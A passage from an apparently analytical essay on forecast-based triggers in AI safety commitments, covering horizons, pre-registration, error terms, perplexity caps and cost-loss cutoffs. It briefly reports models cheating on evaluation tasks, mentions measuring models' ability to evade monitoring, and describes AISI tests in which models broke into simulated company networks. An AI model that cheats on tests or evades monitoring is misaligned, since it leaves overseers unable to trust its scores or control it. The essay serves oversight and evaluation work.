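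The crossing is not dated back to day 180 because nobody could have observed it that day, and if future inventions could change past results, every forecast would stay open forever. There is still a case for the earlier date, since a thief who copied the weights then could have built the better tools afterwards. A developer worried about such theft can set a lower pass mark for the security safeguards.

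The limit on computing should be based on what the attacker in the threat scenario could spend. Karnofsky's hypothetical bioweapon maker had about $50,000. If each sealed task stood for a whole project of that kind, a test at the full budget could cost up to $5 million per run, or $15 million for three. A company could reasonably test at $1,000 per task and lower the pass mark to compensate, provided it explains how it calculated the reduction. The test also needs a minimum level of effort, because a company could keep the score down by not trying hard. A crude way to set that minimum is to base the test's tools on those the company sells or uses itself.

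### Doubtful results and who rules on them

OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and said on 1 September that Astra had it. A forecast that Astra would reach Critical by 15 August would have been correct only if the first statement counted as reaching Critical.

There are good reasons to count a developer's inability to rule out a capability as the event. Developers act at that point, so that is when they need the safeguards. But the event then depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model. A company with poor tests can rule out very little, so its forecasters would be predicting whether the company will still be uncertain.

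A company can reduce the problem by turning "cannot rule out" into a number. In three runs of the sealed test, the model makes 300 attempts, and an average score of 45 or less is low enough to reject a true success rate of 50% at the conventional 5% level. The company could therefore count any average above 45 as a result that cannot rule out a crossing. A model gaining six points every 30 days would reach 45 about 25 days before it reached 50. If its score instead multiplied by 1.6 every 30 days, the difference would be about a week. This rule accounts only for chance variation in the scores, not for the larger doubt about whether the tasks represent the danger. The example definition keeps the threshold at 50 because it is less open to dispute, but a company whose halt depends on "cannot rule out" should forecast the earlier event, an average above 45.

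If the company never ran a test, the result is also in doubt. This should count as a crossing, even though that may seem harsh, because any other rule would reward the company for not testing.

Someone also has to apply the definition. The company has a financial interest in finding that no threshold was crossed, and its forecasters have an interest in whichever answer makes them look accurate. Painter worries that companies will publish detailed test results that no outside expert reads closely enough to say whether they support the conclusion. Naming an outside evaluator in advance makes at least one outsider responsible for doing so. Outsiders can also disagree, as METR's staff did over whether Anthropic had doubled its pace of research, so the definition should require the evaluator to count solved tasks rather than interpret a phrase like "substantial acceleration".

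### How far ahead to forecast

The 120-day horizon calculated earlier assumed that the company starts building safeguards on the day the forecast reaches the cutoff. In practice people have to check the calculation, brief the executives and approve the spending. If the company allows 14 days for this, the horizon becomes

$$H = \underbrace{90}_{\text{build}} + \underbrace{30}_{\text{gap between forecasts}} + \underbrace{14}_{\text{decide}} = 134 \text{ days}.$$

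The forecast horizon has to cover the time needed to prepare safeguards, the time between receiving a forecast and starting that work, and the interval between forecasts. Suppose a crossing occurs on day 163. The safeguards take 90 days, so work has to start by day 73, and the company needs the forecast 14 days earlier, by day 59. The last forecast before then is on day 30, which is 133 days before the crossing. With a 120-day horizon, that forecast would cover crossings only up to day 150. The day-60 forecast would include the crossing, but the safeguards would be ready a day late.

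An error of one day hardly matters, but the error can reach 14 days, and estimates of lead times are often wrong by much more. If the build took 120 days instead of 90, the company would need a horizon of 164 days, so it should use a pessimistic estimate of the build time rather than the engineers' best guess. With a 90-day build, forecasting every week would shorten the horizon to 111 days, which may be the easiest improvement.

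Testing every 30 days adds another delay, because a model may cross the threshold almost a month before the next test. The evaluator can correct the date afterwards by testing the checkpoints saved between tests and using the date of the earliest one that reaches the threshold. This makes the scoring of the forecasts fairer, but the company may still have had a dangerous model for up to a month without knowing it.

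The horizon also changes the probability, so a company that announces a cutoff without a horizon has made only a weak commitment. In the estimate used earlier for the EU code, the chance of a crossing was 25% by day 120 and 45% by day 180. If the extra 20 points are spread evenly, the chance by day 134 is about 30%. Adding two weeks to the horizon raises the forecast by almost five points, even though the model has not changed.

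### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Suppose the forecast on day 60 is 60%, the cutoff is 50%, and the company responds by pausing training. By day 194, no crossing has occurred. The evidence fits both a critic's claim that the forecast was a false alarm and the company's claim that the pause worked.

The problem goes deeper than scoring. Let q(p) be the true probability of a crossing once the company has announced the forecast p. If it carries on below the cutoff and pauses at or above it, then perhaps

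$$q(p)=\begin{cases}60\% & \text{if } p<50\%\\ 5\% & \text{if } p\ge 50\%.\end{cases}$$

An accurate forecast would need q(p) = p, where q(p) is the true probability of the event once p is announced, and no number satisfies this. Announcing 60% makes the true probability 5%, and announcing 5% makes it 60%, so even a perfect forecaster could not announce the right probability.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can still be accurate when people react to it, provided that the reaction is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020 under the name "performative prediction". They call a prediction rule stable if it is still the best rule for the data its use produces, and they show that repeated retraining settles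 on such a rule if, among other conditions, the data shift only mildly in response. A cutoff is about the worst case for these results because the company's whole reaction happens at one probability.

The difficulty largely disappears if the trigger starts work on safeguards and leaves training alone. The probability of a crossing is then 60% whatever the company announces, and anyone can check on day 194 whether it happened. Security work can still slow training a little. If monitoring with as much overhead as Astra's cut the example run's speed by a fifth from day 60, a crossing due on day 150 would move to about day 173, well within the horizon.

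If the action does affect training, the company can forecast a conditional event, the crossing that would happen if it completed the training plan it has declared. With D for the completion of that plan, the trigger becomes

$$P_t(t < T \le t+H \mid D) \ge c \;\Rightarrow\; A.$$

An accurate forecast is now possible, because the pause no longer changes what the forecasters are estimating. If the company pauses, the forecast is void rather than wrong. The declared plan must specify the computing power, data and methods, so that people can tell whether the company followed it.

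The company may never be able to test the most important forecasts. If every forecast above the cutoff leads to a pause, the company can score only the forecasts below it. It will learn how often crossings followed low forecasts but never how often high forecasts would have been false alarms, which are what opponents of the commitment will complain about. The company would also never discover that a forecaster was exaggerating risk.

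A forecast conditional on completing the plan can also understate the risk of carrying it out, if staff would stop the run when they saw warning signs. Suppose there is a 40% chance that warning signs appear during the run, and that the chance of a crossing is 90% with them and 40% without them. A company that trained to the end regardless would face a 60% chance overall. If a second company's staff stop the run whenever they see warning signs, it completes the plan only in the safer cases, so the probability of a crossing given completion is 40%. The cutoff of 50% would stop the first company but not the second, although both face the same model on day 60. The condition should therefore say "if the company carries out the plan whatever it sees on the way".

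The same problem arises in decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. In these markets, people bet on what will happen if an organisation takes a particular decision, and the organiser cancels the bets if the organisation decides otherwise. Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues showed in 2011 that, to fully preserve the incentives for honest forecasts, the organisation must give every option some chance of selection and adjust the payments for that chance. Under a safety commitment, a company would therefore have to continue training after a randomly chosen share of alarms, say one in twenty. That would produce valuable data about false alarms, but no company could defend it when the alarm is about a weapon.

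The company can get some of the data more safely by running the same procedure on harmless events, such as the day a model will solve 20 of the sealed tasks, or half of an ordinary coding test. High forecasts of these events trigger no action, so the company can score all of them. This evidence is only indirect, since a method that works at 20% may fail at 50%, but it could at least expose a forecaster who exaggerates everything.

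### Perplexity as a simpler event

Much of this trouble comes from choosing an ability as the event. Perplexity is much easier to measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist reported the company's own perplexity figures and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). He suggested that the industry commit not to pass certain limits, based mainly on perplexity but also on other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made the broader case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

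Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Text comes in small pieces called tokens. If the model gives probability p to each token that actually comes next, its loss L is the average of −ln p over N tokens, and its perplexity is e to the power L:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{L}.$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better.

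Loss usually falls along a regular curve as developers add computing power and data, so a company can predict a training run's final loss fairly well. Dangerous abilities are much less regular and so harder to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the difficulty to multiple-choice tests. A model's score on these tests depends on how much probability it gives to the specific wrong answers listed as well as to the right one, and each step from the raw probabilities to the final score weakens the link with scale.

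The regularity holds within a given way of training, but not necessarily from year to year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, followed by a huge improvement up to GPT-6.2. Extending the flat part through 2026 would have produced a badly wrong forecast. The researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape may be partly an artefact of the measurement.

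The bigger problem is knowing which capabilities a given perplexity implies. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. A company could forecast its next model's perplexity with great confidence and still have no idea whether that model can hack into a bank.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it has three drawbacks as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures.

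- Loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and a lower score too, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- Companies can game it. Changes to training can make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker, at almost no cost.
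- It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Data can show how much models improve at a fixed perplexity, at least when their weights are public. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall (13.3 points). The gain is only about 2.5 points over a 134-day horizon, but nearly 14 over two years. A limit that matched a dangerous ability when the company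 set it would therefore be about a year of overall progress too lenient after two years. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading closed models, especially if a cap made reinforcement learning the only way to improve them.

Some people who accept most of these criticisms still want the limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable, and that detecting subtler tricks would require skilled auditors. They favour a limit anyway, if a reasonable third party rules on it, because they think AI development should slow down now whatever any particular model can do. On that view, it hardly matters that perplexity is a poor guide to specific dangers, as Pachocki's post acknowledges.

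It matters a great deal for a forecast trigger, which is meant to have particular safeguards ready for a particular danger. Kaplan would track three things besides loss: the capability of the fully trained model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first is close to what the sealed tasks measure. A company could use loss as one input to its forecast and still define the event by results on the sealed tasks. Its probabilities would be less certain than a forecast of perplexity, but they would concern the ability that the safeguards are designed for.

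## Fixing the forecasting procedure in advance

People who agree on what counts as a crossing can still get very different forecasts from the same test scores if they fit different curves. In the example run, fitting one curve to the first two scores gives a crossing around day 133, while another gives none during training. A third common choice, a straight line on the log-odds scale explained below, gives a crossing around day 152. Pre-registration stops a company from choosing its curve, and therefore its forecast, after seeing the scores.

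Choosing a forecasting method after seeing the results can lead a company to miss justified alarms, even if everyone is honest. Suppose the company has five reasonable methods, and each gives a forecast above the cutoff in 80% of the cases where an alarm is justified. If the staff look at all five forecasts and find the lowest one most convincing, they raise the alarm only when all five are above the cutoff. If the methods' errors are independent, that happens in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of those cases. Real methods share much of their data, so the drop from 80% would be smaller.

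### Evidence from heart trials and small models

In medicine, Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was listed in the public register ClinicalTrials.gov before publication. All 25 of the later ones were, which meant naming their main outcome in advance. The treatment showed a significant benefit on the main outcome in 17 of the 30 earlier trials (57%) and in 2 of the 25 later ones (8%).

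The later trials also suggest how this could happen. In 12 of the 25, the treatment significantly improved some cardiovascular measure other than the declared one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half of the 25 trials might have counted as successes, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. They found some other explanations unconvincing. For example, about the same share of trials compared the treatment with a placebo in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved by 2000, which makes a further benefit harder to show, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. Also, several of the "registered" trials began in the early 1990s, before the 1997 law that created the register, so their researchers cannot have registered them in advance.

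The study is even weaker evidence about forecasting. The researchers in these trials could choose among outcomes, whereas a company would be choosing among methods, and registering a bad method does not make it accurate. It is still reasonable to conclude that experts who can choose after seeing the results will tend to find what they hope for, and a developer will usually hope for a low probability.

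Howe (2026) tested this more directly in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* by registering forecasts of when small language models would learn to continue a sequence they had seen earlier in the text. In 30 models that differed only in their random starting point, a particular internal component formed about 975 training steps, or roughly 15% of the run, before this ability appeared. Howe then fixed a rule that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the component passed a set level. The rule was right for all 10 fresh models of one new kind and 9 of 10 of another.

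Registration also exposed methods that did not work. One warning sign that had seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice in earlier experiments failed its registered test, and turned out to have been detecting mostly the experimenters' own interventions. Howe also built an artificial language in which models formed the component for another reason. In that language, the component alone set off a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop. Requiring a second, simultaneous signal removed the false alarms. Howe's approach depends on already knowing which internal component comes before an ability, and the timing tests used only very small models.

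### What the protocol has to fix

A protocol for the example run would have to settle at least nine things.

1. **Input data and cut-off date.** The protocol names the tests and the last day whose scores count. It also specifies how the company prepares a checkpoint for testing. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends prompting all models in the same way and separating inability from refusal. It also warns that a test of an early-stage model may not be informative before fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model for use.
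2. **Models included.** A general rule, such as "every model of this family above a certain size", leaves less room for dropping an inconvenient result than a decision about each model.
3. **The method.** This is the exact curve to fit, or the names of the people or AI models who will make the forecast and the instructions they will receive.
4. **The error term.** This determines how far the result may plausibly fall from the central forecast.
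5. **Missing and failed tests.** Suppose a model solves 46 of the 100 tasks honestly and cheats on another eight. Its score is 46% if cheating counts as failure, 54% if it counts as success, and exactly 50% if the company drops those tasks. This happens in practice: METR (2026) found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.
6. **Combining forecasts.** If a curve gives 11% and a panel gives 6%, a 10% cutoff fires under a rule that takes the higher number but not under one that takes the average.
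7. **Code version.** This includes the software libraries and any random seeds, since a small numerical difference matters when a forecast is close to the cutoff.
8. **Schedule.** The company forecasts every 30 days and cannot add extra forecasts whenever it dislikes the last one.
9. **What happens if the method cannot run.** The protocol names a simpler backup method. If that fails too, the company acts as if the forecast had reached the cutoff, because otherwise it would gain by letting the method break.

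The protocol should also state the method's assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists seven that developers make when they use tests to predict future models' abilities. One is that developers are tracking everything that improves a model, including architecture, data and computing power. Another is that warning signs will appear long enough before a dangerous ability for someone to notice them. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and defend such assumptions, and want development to stop if the defence is inadequate.

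A protocol can turn some assumptions into checks. For example, it might limit the curve to runs that have the same architecture as the models in the fit and use at most ten times the computing power of the largest one. Forecasters would use the backup method for any run that fails the check.

### How the error term decides the result

Suppose the company has trained six smaller models, each with three times the computing power of the one before, and tested them on the sealed tasks. The example run will use four times the computing power of the largest of the six. The company converts each score s to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), so that every forecast stays between 0% and 100%. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0.

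A straight line through the six results predicts final log-odds of −1.0 for the example run, a score of 27%. The company makes this forecast on day 60, the first time its 134-day horizon covers the end of training. If scores rise throughout the run and the forecast error is normal with standard deviation σ, the chance of a crossing is

$$P=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{0-(-1.0)}{\sigma}\right)=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}\right),$$

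where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Assume for now a cutoff of 10%.

| What the error term covers | σ | Chance of reaching 50% | Does a 10% cutoff fire? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Scatter of the six models around the line | 0.57 | 4% | No |
| The scatter, plus uncertainty about the line itself | 0.80 | 11% | Yes |
| Size of the company's misses in past forecasts | 1.2 | 20% | Yes |

The trigger fires for any σ above 0.78, although the central forecast is 27% in every row.

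The second row follows from the standard formula for predicting a new point from a fitted line. With x as the logarithm of computing power, x₀ its value for the example run and x̄ its average over the six models,

$$\sigma = 0.57\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{6}+\frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2}} = 0.57\sqrt{1+0.17+0.81}\approx 0.80.$$

The last term grows as the company extrapolates further beyond the models it has. A company could still defend 0.57 if many other model families had followed the same slope, leaving little doubt about the line. With only six models, a careful statistician would also replace the normal distribution with Student's t, which has fatter tails. This raises the 4% figure to 8% and the 11% figure to 14%.

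Errors in past forecasts are the most relevant evidence because they include surprises that a fitted line can't account for, but there are few of them. If the σ estimate of 1.2 came from four earlier forecasts, a 95% interval for the true σ would run from about 0.7 to 3.4, and the chance of a crossing would range from 8% to 39%.

The choice of models matters as much. If the smallest model's log-odds were 0.62 above the line, leaving that model out would move the central forecast from 27% to 37%. A forecaster could easily justify either excluding it as "too small to be representative" or keeping it.

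Registration requires the company to defend its choice of σ before anyone knows that the line will predict 27%, though it cannot establish which σ is right.

### How well capabilities can be predicted

In published research, forecasts are most accurate when a company predicts a model's score from models of the same kind that are not much smaller. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested this by fitting a curve to models trained with less computing power, predicting the score of the model trained with the most, and comparing the prediction with the actual score. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's computing power. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted curve became unreliable. The example run's fourfold gap is well within this range.

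Abilities that appear suddenly are harder to forecast. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes a 2024 method that partly addresses this. Fine-tuning small models on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. The pattern predicts whether the ability will appear in models with up to four times the computing power, so a company planning a tenfold increase would be outside that range.

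Most methods also need data that a company may lack. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), most require either models trained at several scales or benchmark scores already well above the minimum.

A company can also extrapolate from the run itself. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed forecasters the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. In the example run, that would mean forecasting on day 36. They scored forecasts on a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last value and 1 is perfect. On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. On the noisier reward curves from reinforcement learning, the figures were 0.43 and 0.13. No method they tried reliably predicted which runs would fail, so the runs a company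 most wants to forecast may be the hardest ones. The study also tested only forecasts of training curves, not of dangerous abilities.

Forecasts based on a written description of a test are much less accurate. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 predicted benchmark scores with an average error of nearly 15 percentage points, though it was better at predicting which of two scores would be higher. If such errors were normally distributed, a predicted score of 27% would leave an 11% chance that the actual score is 50% or more.

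Repeated testing is impractical for some events because each test is a months-long study of human volunteers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using public benchmark scores to predict how much a new model would help people do harm, based on studies of older models. It reports no results yet.

The errors may also be lopsided. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) used small samples of 44 prompts to forecast the worst behaviour that eleven models would show across many more. For every model, the forecast was too low for at least some sample sizes. In the worst case for the largest Gemma 3 model, the real probability was 246 times the forecast. The paper studied rare bad behaviour rather than ability, but a company faces a similar problem when it forecasts the best result an attacker could get from a model. If its forecasts also tend to be too low, a symmetrical error term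 would understate the danger.

### When every earlier attempt failed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on simulated company networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) gives results for its hardest network so far. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt to break in. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

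Some conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network while they attacked it. A setup error also gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them login details. But the network had automated security controls and, unlike earlier networks, no deliberately planted way in.

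If Sol had made 12 attempts and failed them all, a forecaster could only have concluded, at the usual 95% level, that its true success rate was between zero and about 22%. The forecaster would also have to adjust the observed rate, because a rate of exactly zero has no log-odds. Adding half a success and half a failure gives a rate of 4%, and adding one of each gives 7%. The starting point would therefore depend on the adjustment as much as on the data, and the forecaster couldn't estimate a slope from a single model.

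Including more models that failed would hardly have helped, because a line fitted to scores of zero is flat, and the forecast would have been that the next model would fail too.

In practice, a forecaster would probably not have had even Sol's failures to work from. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive saying that the models succeeded the first time AISI ran the tests, and that AISI had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

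The jump was probably less abrupt than it appears from the results. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, so with a 40-hour limit it would have succeeded in fewer than half of its runs.

Tests with partial scores show large but less dramatic progress between the same two models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, success rose from 27% to 59% on one set of simulated attacks. On another set, it rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, 15% to 30% on medium ones and 17% to 39% on hard ones. These are gains of 0.9 to 2.3 in log-odds. Going from a 22% success rate to 76%, the lowest rate compatible with Astra's 11 successes, is a gain of 2.4, so the result on AISI's network does not necessarily mean that progress was much faster there.

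Counting the steps a model completes can also give early warning. On an earlier AISI network, where the full attack required 32 steps, AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 on average. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. Before then, a record of complete successes alone would have contained only zeros, even though Opus 4.6 was already completing half the steps on average.

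A pass-or-fail test is a poor basis for a forecast. The 100 sealed tasks should include some that today's models can already do, and the protocol should specify that the method cannot run if every score is zero. Otherwise the company would produce a reassuringly low probability when it knows least.

### Curves, people and AI forecasters

A company can fix a statistical procedure almost completely, so that anyone with the same code and data gets the same probability. But a curve fitted to scores and computing power cannot reflect a new training method that the company adopts on day 50, unless the protocol already includes that method.

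A panel of people can take such news into account, but the company can fix much less about the panel in advance. The company can specify the members, the question's wording, the information they receive, the deadline and the rule for combining their answers. It can't fix how they think, and they may leave or influence one another. If five people answer 2%, 4%, 8%, 15% and 40%, the median is 8% and the mean is about 14%, so the panel's forecast exceeds a 10% cutoff only if the combining rule uses the mean.

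People's record of forecasting AI progress is not especially reassuring. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that in a tournament the institute ran, forecasters with strong general records gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while specialists gave 24.6%. These figures leave out advances that did not happen, so they cannot prove that either group was badly calibrated, but they suggest that a panel of good general forecasters might have set off a trigger too late. Thesis9 reports that AISI's own experts also had to raise their forecasts repeatedly during 2026.

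Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes an automated dashboard launched in September 2026. Four leading AI models estimate the probability of various disasters, and the dashboard shows the unweighted median of their estimates. At launch the models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Their median probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 was 6%, compared with 2% from a panel of human experts who had answered a similar question a few months earlier.

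A company could register the instructions, the information each model may use, the number of repetitions and the rule for combining forecasts, and could rerun the whole procedure cheaply. The dashboard would need changes before it could work as a trigger, because it always uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on a general capability index, so the forecasters change whenever a higher-scoring one appears. On the 2050 question, individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so a change of models could move the median even if nothing had happened in the world. Changing models is sensible for a dashboard that aims to give the best current estimate, but a trigger should use the same model versions throughout a training run.

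Fixing the forecasting procedure in advance is difficult with closed models, which run only on their makers' computers, because the makers can change or withdraw them. The company could instead keep its own copy of an open-weight model, but its forecasts would be somewhat less accurate. *QuantSightBench* (2026) found that open-weight models were noticeably worse than the leading closed models at giving ranges for uncertain quantities.

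Even the closed models were overconfident. The best model's 90% ranges contained the true answer only 79% of the time. Newer models generally did better than older ones, so today's are probably less overconfident. But if a forecaster as overconfident as the best model tested had supplied the σ of 0.80 in the example run, the correct σ would be about 1.05, and the chance of a crossing would be 17% instead of 11%.

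A protocol can include a fixed correction for this, based on earlier forecasts. It can also combine several forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a forum review, reports that 86% of the winners of one 2025 competition for AI forecasters did so.

The best reason to include AI forecasters is that they can use written descriptions of a training run. Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed in a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of the run, so the early curves gave no useful clue. The two best language models read a description of the change and correctly predicted which run would end up better in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at that point was right 46% of the time.

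For the example run, it would therefore make sense to use a curve as the main forecast and a fixed set of AI models as a second one, with registered weights for combining them. A human panel could be allowed to raise the result but not lower it. This would produce more false alarms, but it would let the panel respond to news that the other methods had missed without letting the company avoid an alarm by arguing for a lower forecast.

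### Updating a frozen method

AI changes quickly, so a forecasting method fixed in January may be useless by June. Howe's experiments show that this danger is real. The rule that the ability would appear about 975 training steps after the warning sign worked on two new kinds of model. But halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, more than doubled that gap.

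Howe replaced the rule rather than stretching it to fit the new results. Under the new rule, the ability appears after about 1.19 times as many steps as the warning sign. Howe froze this rule too and tested it on five new runs with a learning rate not used before, and it was right in all five.

A company can do the same between training runs. It can amend the protocol at any time, but each amendment is dated and applies only to runs that start later. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers some way behind the leaders, is a partial precedent. It has the developer estimate how much computing power would take its models past certain thresholds, and discuss these estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months. A committee must approve any change to the framework at least two weeks before the developer adopts it, and the developer keeps a public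 list of changes along with the old versions. But the template would allow a change to take effect in the middle of a run, when the developer may already know whether the change will raise or lower the forecast.

The rule about later runs has a loophole. A company that disliked its day-60 forecast could stop the run, amend the protocol, and continue from the last checkpoint under a new name. To prevent this, a run that starts from an existing checkpoint should keep the old protocol until the original run was due to end (day 180 in the example). After that, the new version can apply. Otherwise, a company that always built on its earlier models could never update its protocol.

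A company will sometimes discover on day 70 that its method is plainly wrong. If the registered forecast is too low, the company can still start work on the safeguards. If it is too high, the company must start building safeguards it may not need yet and bear the cost until the next run. An unnecessary trigger is tolerable when it only starts a 90-day build, but much harder to accept when it stops training. A company that attaches a halt to its forecast will therefore want shorter runs between amendments, or a narrow exception for errors such as a bug in the code, with someone outside the company deciding whether the exception applies.

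## Choosing the probability cutoff

On day 60 of the example run, the forecast chance of a crossing was 11%. That fires the trigger if the cutoff is 10%, but so far we have only assumed that cutoff.

People who use weather forecasts have long faced the same problem. A farmer, for example, has to decide how likely frost must be before covering the crop is worthwhile. The standard answer is the cost-loss model, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, attributes to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977).

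### The cost-loss model

Let p be the probability of a crossing within the horizon. Acting early costs C. If the crossing happens and the company has no safeguards ready, the loss is L. Acting early prevents a fraction e of that loss.

A company that does nothing expects to lose pL. A company that acts pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L. Acting is cheaper when

$$C + p(1-e)L < pL, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{eL}.$$

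In the example run, the 90-day build costs $20 million, an unprotected crossing causes an average loss of $400 million, and safeguards that are ready in time prevent half of that loss. The cutoff is therefore 20/(0.5 × 400), or 10%. Building safeguards for ten such runs would cost $200 million. If each run has a 10% chance of a crossing, on average one of the ten will have one, and the safeguards will prevent a $200 million loss, so the company breaks even.

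C should include only what the company would save by not acting. If it would have to build the same safeguards after a crossing, it wastes the $20 million only if no crossing occurs, and the cutoff falls to C/(C + eL), or about 9%. Safeguards built before one model needs them may also be useful for the next, which lowers C further.

L should include harm to people outside the company, since preventing that harm is the point of the commitment. The $400 million is an average over very different outcomes. For instance, four out of five unprotected crossings might do no serious damage, and the fifth might cause a $2 billion disaster.

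### Lower cutoffs for cheaper actions

The cutoff rises in proportion to the price of the action. With the same avoidable loss of $200 million, three actions of different cost give very different cutoffs:

| Action | Cost | Cutoff |
|---|---:|---:|
| Run extra tests and plan the safeguards | $2 million | 1% |
| Build the safeguards | $20 million | 10% |
| Pause training | $100 million | 50% |

A commitment with a single cutoff would therefore trigger most actions at the wrong time. If the cutoff were 10%, the company would start planning too late and stop training too soon. With graded cutoffs, the company would respond to the 11% forecast on day 60 by starting the tests and the build while continuing to train.

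The table treats each action in isolation, but in practice the company would already have started the build before it considered a pause. If the build halves the $400 million loss, a pause that prevents 80% of the remaining $200 million saves $160 million. If the pause costs $100 million, its cutoff is 100/160, or about 63%. If it costs $200 million, the cutoff is 125%, so on these figures it would never be worthwhile.

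A forecast may not be worth consulting when the precaution costs very little compared with the loss it could prevent. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) measured how much several weather models help users with different cost-loss ratios. For variables including rain and wind, the models provided little or no value to users whose ratio was below 1%. AI forecasters have far less to learn from than weather forecasters, who check their work against new data every day, so AI forecasters are unlikely to be able to tell a 0.5% chance of a crossing from a 2% chance. The company might as well spend the $2 million before every large run.

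Companies can grade the events they forecast as well as the actions they take. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that companies replace their broad capability thresholds with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the components of a dangerous ability. A company could forecast some of these separately and attach a cheap action to each, such as ordering hardware when a model is likely to become able to perform one step of an attack. Pistillo wants standards bodies to write the list so that companies cannot each choose components that suit them.

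### The value of waiting

The formula treats the decision as now or never, but the company will make another forecast in 30 days. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, criticised the usual cost-loss treatment of hurricanes for this reason. In their model, the decision maker knows that forecasts will improve as the storm approaches, and weighs preparing now against waiting for a better forecast.

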